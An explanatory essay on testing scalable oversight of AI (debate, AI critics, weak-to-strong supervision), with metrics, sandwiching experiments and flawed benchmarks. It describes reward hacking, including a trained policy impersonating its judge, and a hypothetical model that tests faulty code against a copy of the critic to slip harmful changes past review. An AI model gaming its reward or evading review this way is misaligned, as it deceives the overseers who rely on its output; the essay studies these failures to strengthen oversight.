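# How to test whether scalable oversight of AI systems works

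## What a test of AI supervision has to show

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check. It is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No rater could reliably tell whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls for supervision (labels, rewards or critiques) that still works once models reach roughly human level.

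In a test of AI supervision, the judge is the person or model that gives the final verdict. The policy is the model being supervised. The supervision procedure is everything that goes into the verdict or the reward, which can include people, judge models, critics, tools and rules.

### Three methods and the failures they target

Debate sets two AI models against each other in front of a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum version in which both models see a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The debate is meant to expose flaws too subtle for the judge to notice alone. In their example, the models are asked where someone should go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. Bali looks better until the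 first model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can easily weigh the issue once a model raises it.

Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. They do offer a theoretical reason to think the judge can be far weaker than the debaters. Suppose the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means it is fast. If one model gives it an answer with supporting evidence, the program can settle the questions in the class NP, whose answers are quick to verify. If it judges a debate between two perfect players, it can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. A debate can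 settle more questions because the judge has to follow only one disputed branch of the argument. A model that lies about how many primes there are below some enormous number must also lie about the lower or upper half of the range. Its opponent names the half, then the quarter, and so on, until the judge only has to check whether one number is prime. Real language models are not perfect players, so the theorem is a reason to try debate but doesn't guarantee how well it will work.

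In some later versions of debate, one model proposes an answer and the other only criticises it. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer before the judge, unopposed. The comparison shows what an opponent adds to hearing one capable model argue. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), much everyday use of AI has the same structure as consultancy, since a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

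In assisted feedback, a human evaluates an output with help from an AI, typically a written critique. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worried that a policy might learn to exploit the evaluator's biases by producing answers that look good but are systematically flawed. A critic as capable as the policy might point out those flaws. The method assumes that the help is easier to judge than the output itself, as when a programmer can confirm a bug someone else has located more easily than find it.

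Weak-to-strong supervision does not correct the supervisor's mistakes. A weaker model labels a set of examples, and developers train a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model may learn to copy the weaker one, errors included, because the training rewards copying. Burns and colleagues hope the stronger model will outperform the weaker one because it may already have picked up the relevant knowledge from its earlier training on huge amounts of text. The labels would then only have to bring out an ability the model already has.

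Debate and assisted feedback are meant to improve the judge's verdicts, while weak-to-strong supervision is meant to train a good model on poor verdicts. A test that measures only the verdicts therefore can't show whether weak-to-strong supervision works.

### Why the methods are hard to test

Testing any of the three methods requires tasks whose answers someone can check, even though the methods are meant for tasks where nobody can. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, attributes this difficulty to the definition of scalable oversight, because the tasks that call for it are exactly those that people struggle to evaluate. If judges ruled on unsolved research problems, an experimenter would have no way to score their verdicts.

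Testers can get round this by using tasks that somebody has already solved and keeping the solutions from the supervision procedure. This gives them held-out truth, meaning reliable knowledge of the right answer that the supervisor lacks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker judge model supplying the reward. They used the answer key only for measurement, and they note that anyone who had such a key in practice would train on it. Bowman and colleagues describe a related design called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise the model and experts score the result.

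Experimenters who check their results against the held-out true labels while still adjusting a method risk fitting the method to those particular tests. Burns and colleagues made such checks many times, and as a precaution they kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of the development work.

Even a clean experiment uses tasks with known answers, so we still have to infer how well supervision works on tasks without them. We would also need experiments to support a theoretical account of how robust a supervision mechanism is, because such an account has premises, such as perfect play or lies being harder to defend than to expose, that real models and judges may not satisfy. The survey mentions an argument that a theoretical account matters more than empirical validation, which is attractive given how awkward the experiments are.

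### Four things that "it works" can mean

A researcher who reports that a supervision method works may be making any of four claims:

1. The judge's verdicts on a fixed set of outputs improve.
2. A model trained on the resulting signal improves.
3. The supervision holds when a model tries to defeat it.
4. The result carries over to real use.

The claim about fixed outputs is the easiest to test. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had stronger models answer programming problems and abstract puzzles, then measured how well weaker judges told right answers from wrong ones, with and without a critic. No model was trained on the judges' verdicts, and Elasky and colleagues say that better labels don't guarantee a better policy, or one that stays good.

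Training is different because the outputs change. A policy rewarded for whatever the judge accepts will drift towards outputs the judge wrongly accepts. This is called reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, the policy was, among other habits, inserting commentary that impersonated the judge in about 90% of cases. Although the judge model stayed the same, a score for its verdicts that was correct at the start of training would soon have been out of date.

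Either of the two claims can be true without the other. In weak-to-strong supervision, nobody improves the labels, yet the student can outperform its teacher. Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4 model on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's level. On language tasks, its performance was typically about halfway between its teacher's and what it could achieve with correct labels.

A test also has to show that supervision holds up against a model that tries to defeat it. Suppose a company uses a judge model to review code changes and wants to know whether adding an AI critic helps. Testers assemble 1,000 changes, 200 of which contain known faults, all ordinary mistakes by a model that was trying to write good code. The judge alone catches 100 of the 200. With the critic, it catches 160 and rejects no more good changes, so its verdicts have clearly improved. The testers then instruct a capable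 model to write 200 changes that each contain a harmful fault and still pass review. The model drafts many versions, tries them on a copy of the critic and submits the ones the copy doesn't flag. The judge and critic together catch 10 of these 200.

Both results are correct. The 80% catch rate is an average over the faults that a non-adversarial model happens to produce, while an adversary can choose from the 20% that the review misses. A larger sample of ordinary faults would make the 80% estimate more precise but give almost no information about the 5%. Before relying on the review, the company needs to know whether the procedure can recognise harmful actions by this model in this setting, a property called local adequacy.

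A test also has to show that a method's results carry over from the experiment to actual use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a study in which nine copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model searched for better ways to do weak-to-strong supervision on two small open models. Two human researchers, working for seven days with existing methods, had closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best performance, and the AI agents closed 97%. Anthropic then used its production training system to try one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no statistically significant improvement.

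Its summary calls this the agents' most effective method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the fuller account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, calls it one of the best and lists it at 78% on the small models. That makes the drop somewhat less steep than in the headline figures, but it is still a drop to half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did a poor job of drawing preferences out of the larger model, but a single trial isn't enough to tell whether they are right. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, would need a result that holds up in the move from small models to a larger one.

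### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

A judge who has to accept or reject an output can err by passing a bad one (a false acceptance) or by rejecting or flagging a good one (a false alarm).

The more familiar term "false positive" can mean opposite errors in different papers, because it depends on what counts as positive. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues and of Elasky and colleagues, positive means that the judge called the answer correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer accepted. In detection work, positive usually means that an item was flagged, so a false positive is a harmless item flagged and a false negative is a bad item missed.

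Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more damage in training than false alarms, because they reward the policy for flawed reasoning, whereas a false alarm only withholds a reward the policy had earned. But false alarms matter too, because a judge could eliminate false acceptances by rejecting everything, and the policy would learn nothing from it.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, does not show any of this. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts all 100 is 70% accurate but catches none of the 30 wrong ones. Researchers use two other measures to detect such a judge. In what follows, $a$ is the number of right answers accepted, $r$ the number of wrong answers rejected, $f$ the number of false acceptances and $g$ the number of false alarms.

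Macro-F1 gives the judge one score for handling right answers and another for handling wrong ones, and takes the plain average:

$$F_1(\text{right}) = \frac{2a}{2a+f+g} \qquad F_1(\text{wrong}) = \frac{2r}{2r+f+g}$$

For the judge who accepts everything, $a$ is 70, $f$ is 30, and $r$ and $g$ are zero. The score is 140/170, or 0.82, on right answers and zero on wrong answers, so the average is 0.41. The two classes count equally, so a judge can't make up for ignoring the rare class by doing well on the common one.

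The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts track the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ar - fg}{\sqrt{(a+f)(a+g)(r+f)(r+g)}}$$

It runs from −1 for a judge who is always wrong, through 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, to 1 for a perfect judge. If a judge always gives the same verdict, the formula comes to zero divided by zero, and the convention is to record 0. Here are four judges facing the same 100 answers:

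| Judge | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers rejected (of 30) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 30 | 30% | 0.23 | 0 |
| Accepts 70 at random (average result) | 49 | 9 | 58% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Checks the work, imperfectly | 49 | 21 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Accuracy is the same for the judge who does some checking and the judge who approves every answer, but macro-F1 and MCC both distinguish them. Three of these judges know nothing about which answers are right. All three have an MCC of zero, but their macro-F1 scores are 0.23, 0.41 and 0.50. A macro-F1 of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones here, and a reader has to work out what an uninformed judge would score before interpreting any macro-F1 value.

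Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share of right answers varied between their settings, and because consultancy tends to make judges agree with whatever the consultant proposes. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC, and use a fall in the judge's MCC during training as their working measure of reward hacking. Accuracy would have been especially misleading there. If a policy improves from 70 right answers in 100 to 75, a judge who accepts everything gains five points of accuracy without judging any better.

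Macro-F1 and MCC don't show which kind of error a judge makes more often. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are right. A lenient judge accepts 45 right answers and 20 wrong ones, while a strict judge accepts 30 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Both have a macro-F1 of 0.74 and an MCC of 0.52, but the lenient judge accepts four times as many wrong answers. Anyone who cares mainly about false acceptances needs the raw counts.

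### How much of the gap a method closes

A gain of six points may be large or trivial depending on how much room there was to improve. Performance gap recovered expresses a gain as a share of that room:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A value of 0 means the method matched the floor, 1 means it reached the ceiling, and a negative value means it did worse than the floor.

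Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time alone, 81% after hearing a debate, and 90% with full access to the evidence. With the unaided judge as the floor, debate recovers 21 of the 30 points between floor and full access, or 0.70. If the judge reaches 75% after listening to a single consultant, and that becomes the floor, debate recovers 6 of 15 points, or 0.40. The debates are the same in both calculations, but the higher figure measures the value of having help, while the lower one measures the value of having an opponent as well.

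Published figures use different floors and ceilings. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's performance as the floor and a strong model trained on true labels as the ceiling. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the floor is a judge who cannot see the text that the questions are about, the ceiling is a judge who can, and debate recovers 60% of the gap between them. Kenton and colleagues report 45% for debate, but their floor is a policy trained with the same weak judge and no critic, and their ceiling is a policy trained on the answer key. The 60% measures a judge's verdicts and the 45% measures a trained model's answers, so comparing them doesn't show which version of debate is better.

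It also helps to look at the accuracy scores behind the percentage. The policies in the Kenton experiment peaked at 72.6% accuracy without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate gained about two points out of a possible 4.7, an effect that Kenton and colleagues call small in absolute terms. Because the gap is so narrow, a one-point error in the debate score would change the recovered share by 21 percentage points. The 77.3% ceiling also comes from a single training run. Even a policy that recovered the entire gap would get more than a fifth of the problems wrong.

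## Where testers get answers the supervisor cannot see

To calculate macro-F1, MCC or performance gap recovered, testers need held-out truth, meaning correct answers that no part of the supervision procedure can access. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI critic helps junior doctors read scans. It could use old scans of patients who later had surgery, because the surgeons saw what was there. The surgeons' findings are held-out truth as long as neither the junior doctors nor the critic can see them. Agreement among three junior doctors can't replace those findings, because all three may miss the same faint shadow.

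The policy, however, is allowed to know the answer. The test is more realistic if it does, because scalable oversight is meant for models that know more than their supervisors. But a critic that memorised the answer key during training can pass it on to the judge, and the method will then look better than it would on a new question.

### Ways to obtain it

The most direct source of these answers is a person who knows more than the supervisor. Having non-experts judge and experts score the result reproduces a gap in knowledge between a model and the people checking it, but it can't reproduce one between a model and all of humanity.

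Testers can also withhold information, for instance by asking a judge questions about a story that only the model has read. An engineer who approves a change without reading the whole codebase is in a similar position. But the judge could answer easily after reading the story, unlike a supervisor who has seen everything and still can't understand it.

If the judge is a weak model, testers can use any existing set of problems that has an answer key and is too hard for the judge. Elasky and colleagues measured the gap in ability within each pair of models by having both solve the problems alone. On abstract puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The gap was much smaller in one of the programming pairs, where the models solved 73.7% and 65.2%. A weak judge model reproduces a difference in ability, and testers can run it thousands of times, but its mistakes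 may differ from those of a tired or hurried person.

Testers can check some answers automatically, by running code against a set of tests or comparing a puzzle grid with the solution. The judge doesn't have access to the checker, so when the answer is code, the judge can only read it. In practice, a reviewer would also run the tests, and would need supervision methods for the requirements nobody has written a test for.

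For forecasts, testers can ask about events that have already happened and give the judge only information from before a cut-off date. This puts the judge in the position of a supervisor who doesn't know the future. It is harder to hide the outcome from the model, which may have learned it from more recent training data. A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since a 70% chance of rain may have been a good forecast even if the day stayed dry.

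Testers can also get answers from a more thorough review than the supervisor's. A company that normally spends five minutes on each output could pick some at random and spend a day on each. This reproduces the situation of a supervisor who is short of time or money, and testers can apply it to the outputs the company actually uses. It misses any fault that the careful reviewers also miss.

Experts can mark the errors in flawed solutions so that testers can check a supervisor's reasons as well as the verdict. This resembles real review, where someone has to identify a problem before anyone can fix it, but the errors may differ from those a deceptive model would choose. Testers can also plant the fault themselves, for example by building a model that conceals an ability.

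### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed an experiment in which researchers choose a task that a model could do better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so that its ability is sandwiched between the two. The non-experts have to get the model to do the task reliably. They can prompt it, retrain it or cross-examine it, but they can't consult experts or anything experts have written.

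Bowman and colleagues use an example from Cotra about GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Its training data contained far more medical research than any clinician could read, along with debunked research and bad advice from social media. The question is whether people with no medical training could get it to give only the good advice. They might accept only the answers it gives consistently, but those can also be wrong.

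The non-experts also have to decide when they have succeeded, so they adjust the model until they are convinced it does the task well. The experts wait until then to compare it with a model trained under expert supervision. If it falls short, researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because people supervising a superhuman model would have no experts to tell them they had failed.

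Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, which asks questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

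For each task, five participants answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat model and another 100 without it. The researchers also tested the model alone. In some of these tests, they showed it five solved examples or had it reason 20 times and kept the reasoning that a second model rated best.

| Condition | MMLU accuracy | QuALITY accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
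| Participants alone, confidence-weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with five solved examples | 61.9% | not run |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants who used the model beat its best solo score by about 10 points on both tasks. The model's help closed 55% of the gap between individual participants' unaided scores and estimated expert scores on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU expert score is uncertain, though, because 90% is a guess at how a committee of experts would do.

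Bowman and colleagues left one participant from each group out of their results. Without any help, these two people scored 84% and 89%, higher than the model's best score, so they weren't the non-experts that sandwiching requires. Excluding them was reasonable, but it left only four people per task and made it harder to see cases where a model's help is useless.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This probably didn't inflate the scores much. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, and participants did the unassisted questions last, when they had the most practice. But showing them the answers removed the hardest part of sandwiching, which is recognising success without being told.

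The confidence ratings suggest that participants would have struggled with that part. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% when they had the model. The group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but about 16 of those answers (19%) were wrong.

### Finding evidence and judging it

The two tasks also tested different kinds of help. On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its long chains of reasoning, and some asked about each answer option separately to expose contradictions. On QuALITY, they mostly used the model to find quotations. One participant's most reliable strategy was to ask a question and then request the passage containing the answer. Even when the model paraphrased, participants could search the story for a distinctive word it had used.

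If a test hides a text from the judge or leaves no time to read it, a model can help just by quoting the right line. Suppose the judge has to say why a character missed a party, and the model quotes the line in which she explains that her train was cancelled. The judge needs no special skill to recognise the answer. The quote is useful evidence, but the test gives little indication of whether the model could help the same judge find a mistake in a proof when every line is already visible.

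Testers can separate the two by running the same comparison with the text hidden and with it visible. If the help makes a difference only when the text is hidden, it probably works by helping the judge find evidence. Elasky and colleagues interpret earlier debate experiments on QuALITY this way, because debate's advantage shrank once judges could see the passage. So they chose tasks in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer.

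Retrieval still matters because an AI agent may produce more logs and code in a night than its supervisor can read in a week, and a critic that points to the ten lines worth reading could prevent a disaster. A hidden-text experiment is good evidence about that situation, but weak evidence about one in which the supervisor reads the ten lines and can't understand them.

### Knowing where the error is

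A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Suppose a proof fails at step 4, but the judge rejects it because of step 7, which looks odd but is correct. The verdict matches the answer key, so the judge gets full credit. The same judge may later reject a sound proof because one of its steps looks odd.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) lets testers check the reasons. It contains five datasets of long solutions, with expert notes on what is wrong in the flawed ones. The subjects include medicine, mathematics, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Some of the errors are natural, such as the mistakes a GPT-4 model made on exam questions in the medical dataset. Two clinicians assessed these, spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. Others are deliberate. For a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts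 revised 165 of the 198 drafts, trying where they could to make the errors harder for a non-expert to spot. The experts also recorded the step at which each solution first goes wrong.

In the conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to say whether each solution was flawed and, if so, to identify the error. On the science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the errors. The two models would have looked about equally good as critics on a test that scored only whether they spotted flawed solutions.

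The models did worst on explanations that give the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and the human baseline was 26%. People who can program evidently disagree about what the fault is, so the scoring may account for part of the difficulty. Recchia and colleagues also used a language model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and that model may favour some styles of explanation.

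On most of the datasets, the best models matched or beat estimated human expert performance. This is a problem for sandwiching, which needs experts who are better than the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest filling the layers with a weak model as the judge, a stronger but imperfect model as the policy, and the experts' annotations as the ground truth. The annotations can be better than any single expert's performance because several people checked them, or because whoever introduced an error knew where it was.

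### When the answer key is wrong

In early 2026 experiments on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python tasks, judges who heard a debate accepted 90% of the programs that failed the benchmark's tests, while judges who saw only the answer accepted 30%. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to faults in the benchmark. In many cases, the tests had wrongly failed debaters' code that did what the specification asked.

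One task, for example, requires a series of dates with one entry for each day in a range, counting both the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the test requires nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten, and the judge accepted it, which counted as a false acceptance in the experiment. Another test requires three files in one folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

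Elasky and colleagues then had language models review every task's debate transcripts, specification and tests. The models flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. They reported 552 ambiguous specifications, 358 broken tests and 243 sets of tests so weak that a trivial program could pass. These totals are uncertain because the researchers compared the models' judgements with those of a stronger model on only five transcripts. But the review independently found nine of ten bugs that users had already reported, so at least some of the faults are real.

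Errors like these can make a good judge look worse than a bad one. Suppose 100 programs fail their tests, but 40 of them meet the specification. A perfect judge accepts those 40 and gets a false acceptance rate of 40%, while a judge who rejects everything gets a rate of zero. These errors are especially likely to affect debate, because debaters have a reason to find every discrepancy between the specification and the tests. Weak tests cause the opposite error, since a judge who accepts a broken program is scored as correct. Rerunning the original debates on corrected tasks would show how much of the 90% was due to errors in the answer key.

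Expert answer keys have similar problems. For 97 of the 319 medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, neither clinician chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed, so they left these questions out of their main results.

The choice of questions probably made the disagreement worse. The questions were meant to be hard, so a set was chosen on which GPT-4 disagreed with the answer key 80% of the time. Suppose a key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions and a model answers 80% of all questions correctly, whether or not the key is right. The model will be marked wrong on 194 questions that it got wrong and on 24 that it got right. Questions with a wrong key make up 3% of the full set but at least 11% of those on which the model is marked wrong. Anyone who builds a test from questions that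 strong models fail should therefore expect a larger share of them to have wrong keys.

A correct answer key can also miss a failure of supervision. In trial debates on mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic approve a solution without checking the step the whole argument depended on. The final number was right, so this would have counted as a success under a key containing only final answers. Elasky and colleagues left such problems out of their main experiments and suggest grading the reasoning with a rubric instead.

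### Tasks that have no answer key

Even if the answer key is perfect, one can object that any task with a key is unlike the tasks that matter. A question has a key because someone settled it, which favours short, clear questions with one right answer. Models may also have had more practice on such questions. Bowman and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had, in effect, some training for the test. In judging a research proposal, by contrast, the supervisor may face a hidden assumption that nobody has thought to check, and two good scientists may disagree about whether the proposal is worth funding. Recchia and colleagues reasonably left out disputed questions, but doing so moves a test further from such cases.

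The best reply is that the difficulty of supervising a task depends on what the supervisor knows. Code is just as hard to review for someone who can't program, whether or not a programmer could review it. A method has some chance of still working when a model slightly surpasses the best experts if it lets non-programmers match programmers, and people who speak only English match translators, without drawing on the experts' knowledge in either case.

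This reply is convincing for small steps beyond expert ability but much less so for large ones, and it doesn't cover tasks where experts disagree about what a good answer would be. Elasky and colleagues tested code and puzzles, but their long-term interest is in tasks such as experimental design, and they call it a hypothesis that their results will carry over to those tasks. Testers can get closer to real use by paying for careful review of a sample of real outputs, or by using a proxy failure, which is a bad behaviour they can check that stands in for one they can't.

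The objection also weakens good results more than bad ones. If non-programmers using a method still miss bugs that any programmer would catch, there is little reason to trust them with code that no programmer understands.

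## Testing whether AI critiques help people find faults

In assisted feedback, testers who know where the faults are can measure the critic's recall, which is the share of real faults it points out, and its precision, which is the share of its comments that are true. A critic that invents many faults has low precision. Testers can also measure whether evaluators reach the right verdict more often with the comments than without them.

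High recall doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 programs, 20 of which contain a fault, and then gets an AI critic that comments on 60 of the 100. The critic points out the real fault in 18 programs and invents a fault in 42 good ones, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 30%. The reviewer might believe all the true comments and half of the false ones. Or she might tire of false alarms, stop looking for faults herself and dismiss two-thirds of the comments without checking them.

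| Reviewer | Faulty programs rejected (of 20) | Good programs rejected (of 80) | Right verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| Believes half of the false comments | 18 | 21 | 77 |
| Dismisses two comments in three | 6 | 14 | 72 |

A bank might accept 17 more false alarms to catch eight more faults. But if the reviewer starts dismissing comments, she catches fewer faults and rejects more good programs than she did alone, even though the critic's recall is still 90%.

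### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by a model and could adopt or edit them. The summaries came from the same model, from people who tried to write good ones, and from people who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot.

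With the critiques, people found flaws in 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without them. The increase could have come just from people accepting bad critiques, so Saunders and colleagues had the people who planted the flaws check the results. Assisted evaluators had found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted evaluators. The checkers judged 71% of the assisted evaluators' critiques valid, and 73% of the unassisted evaluators'.

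Assistance raised recall and barely changed precision. Assisted evaluators made more invalid criticisms because they made more criticisms overall, about 0.39 invalid ones per summary with help and 0.23 without, calculated from the published figures. Part of the gain in recall probably came from the model pointing evaluators to material they hadn't read, since most of its critiques identified something missing from the summary and evaluators had been told to read only as much of the text as they needed.

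Assisted evaluators rated the model's summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The experiment had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so it didn't establish whether the evaluators' verdicts improved.

A critic might also detect that an answer is bad without being able to say why. This is a problem for supervision because an evaluator can check a stated fault but not a bare score. To measure the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing the better one. One used the model's score for whether an answer contained flaws. The other used the model's written critiques, and counted an answer as worse if its critique was valid and severe.

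Choosing summaries by score gave better results than choosing them by critique, by about the same margin for small and large models. Scores also worked better on a logic puzzle, but critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension. Unstated faults may not explain the whole gap on summaries. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a particular person's writing style and predict that this person's summaries tend to be flawed.

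### Planted bugs and natural bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of code rather than summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, mostly on planted bugs. Contractors inserted subtle errors into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also tried to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

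CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than contractors from the same pool, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues also tested it on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a rater had caught. They report that people preferred CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs to human ones 63% of the time. However, OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the 63% as a preference over ChatGPT's critiques rather than human ones.

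The planted bugs were severe and hard to spot, but they differed from the errors models usually make. The natural bugs were typically easier to spot, since a person had already found each one. Neither set included natural bugs that people overlook, which are the ones a critic is most useful for finding.

McAleese and colleagues came closer to testing for such bugs by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as heavily. This comparison probably overstates how much CriticGPT helps, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and the reviewers had read its critiques before judging them.

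Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but no more complete than the model's own. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly improved the precision of its critiques. They invented fewer bugs than the model did by itself, but still reported more invented or trivial problems than unaided contractors. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after reading about bugs that don't exist.

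A critic that makes more comments tends to catch more bugs and invent more. The right balance depends on what each comment costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer that gives up some recall because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

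$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{saving} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 30% chance of exposing a bug that would waste an hour is worth making, because it saves an average of 18 minutes and takes up an average of 12, 5 for checking and 7 for false alarms. A comment about a typo that would waste 2 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct.

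When the AI reviewer comments on a code change at OpenAI, the author alters the code 52.7% of the time. This suggests that many comments are useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer misses or whether developers do better with it. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall, but only on issues that people had already identified.

### Person alone, model alone and both together

A fair test of assistance must score the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model's help on the same items. Suppose the person alone is right 70% of the time, the model alone 90%, and the person with help 80%. The help raised the person's accuracy by 10 points, but the person could have scored 90% by copying the model's verdict every time. Human review therefore made the final verdicts less accurate, which a comparison with only the unaided person would not show.

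If the combination beats both the person and the model, researchers call the result complementarity. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment achieved it on both tasks. Complementarity requires people and models to make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two quantities that show how much there is to gain:

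$$\text{opportunity} = P(\text{person right, model wrong}) \qquad \text{risk} = P(\text{person wrong, model right})$$

Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 items on topics such as unsafe actions by AI agents, deception and factual claims. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the items, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the items (the opportunity), and only the model was right on 15.5% (the risk). Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore score 78.0%. The opportunity may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%.

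One way to decide when to believe the person over the model is to accept the model's verdict when its confidence is high and ask people about the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with web search was right on 87.7% of them, and people deciding by majority vote were right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly inflated.

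This method can't correct mistakes the AI makes confidently, because no person reviews them. Going by the published figures, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that no person reviewed. Even if people had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

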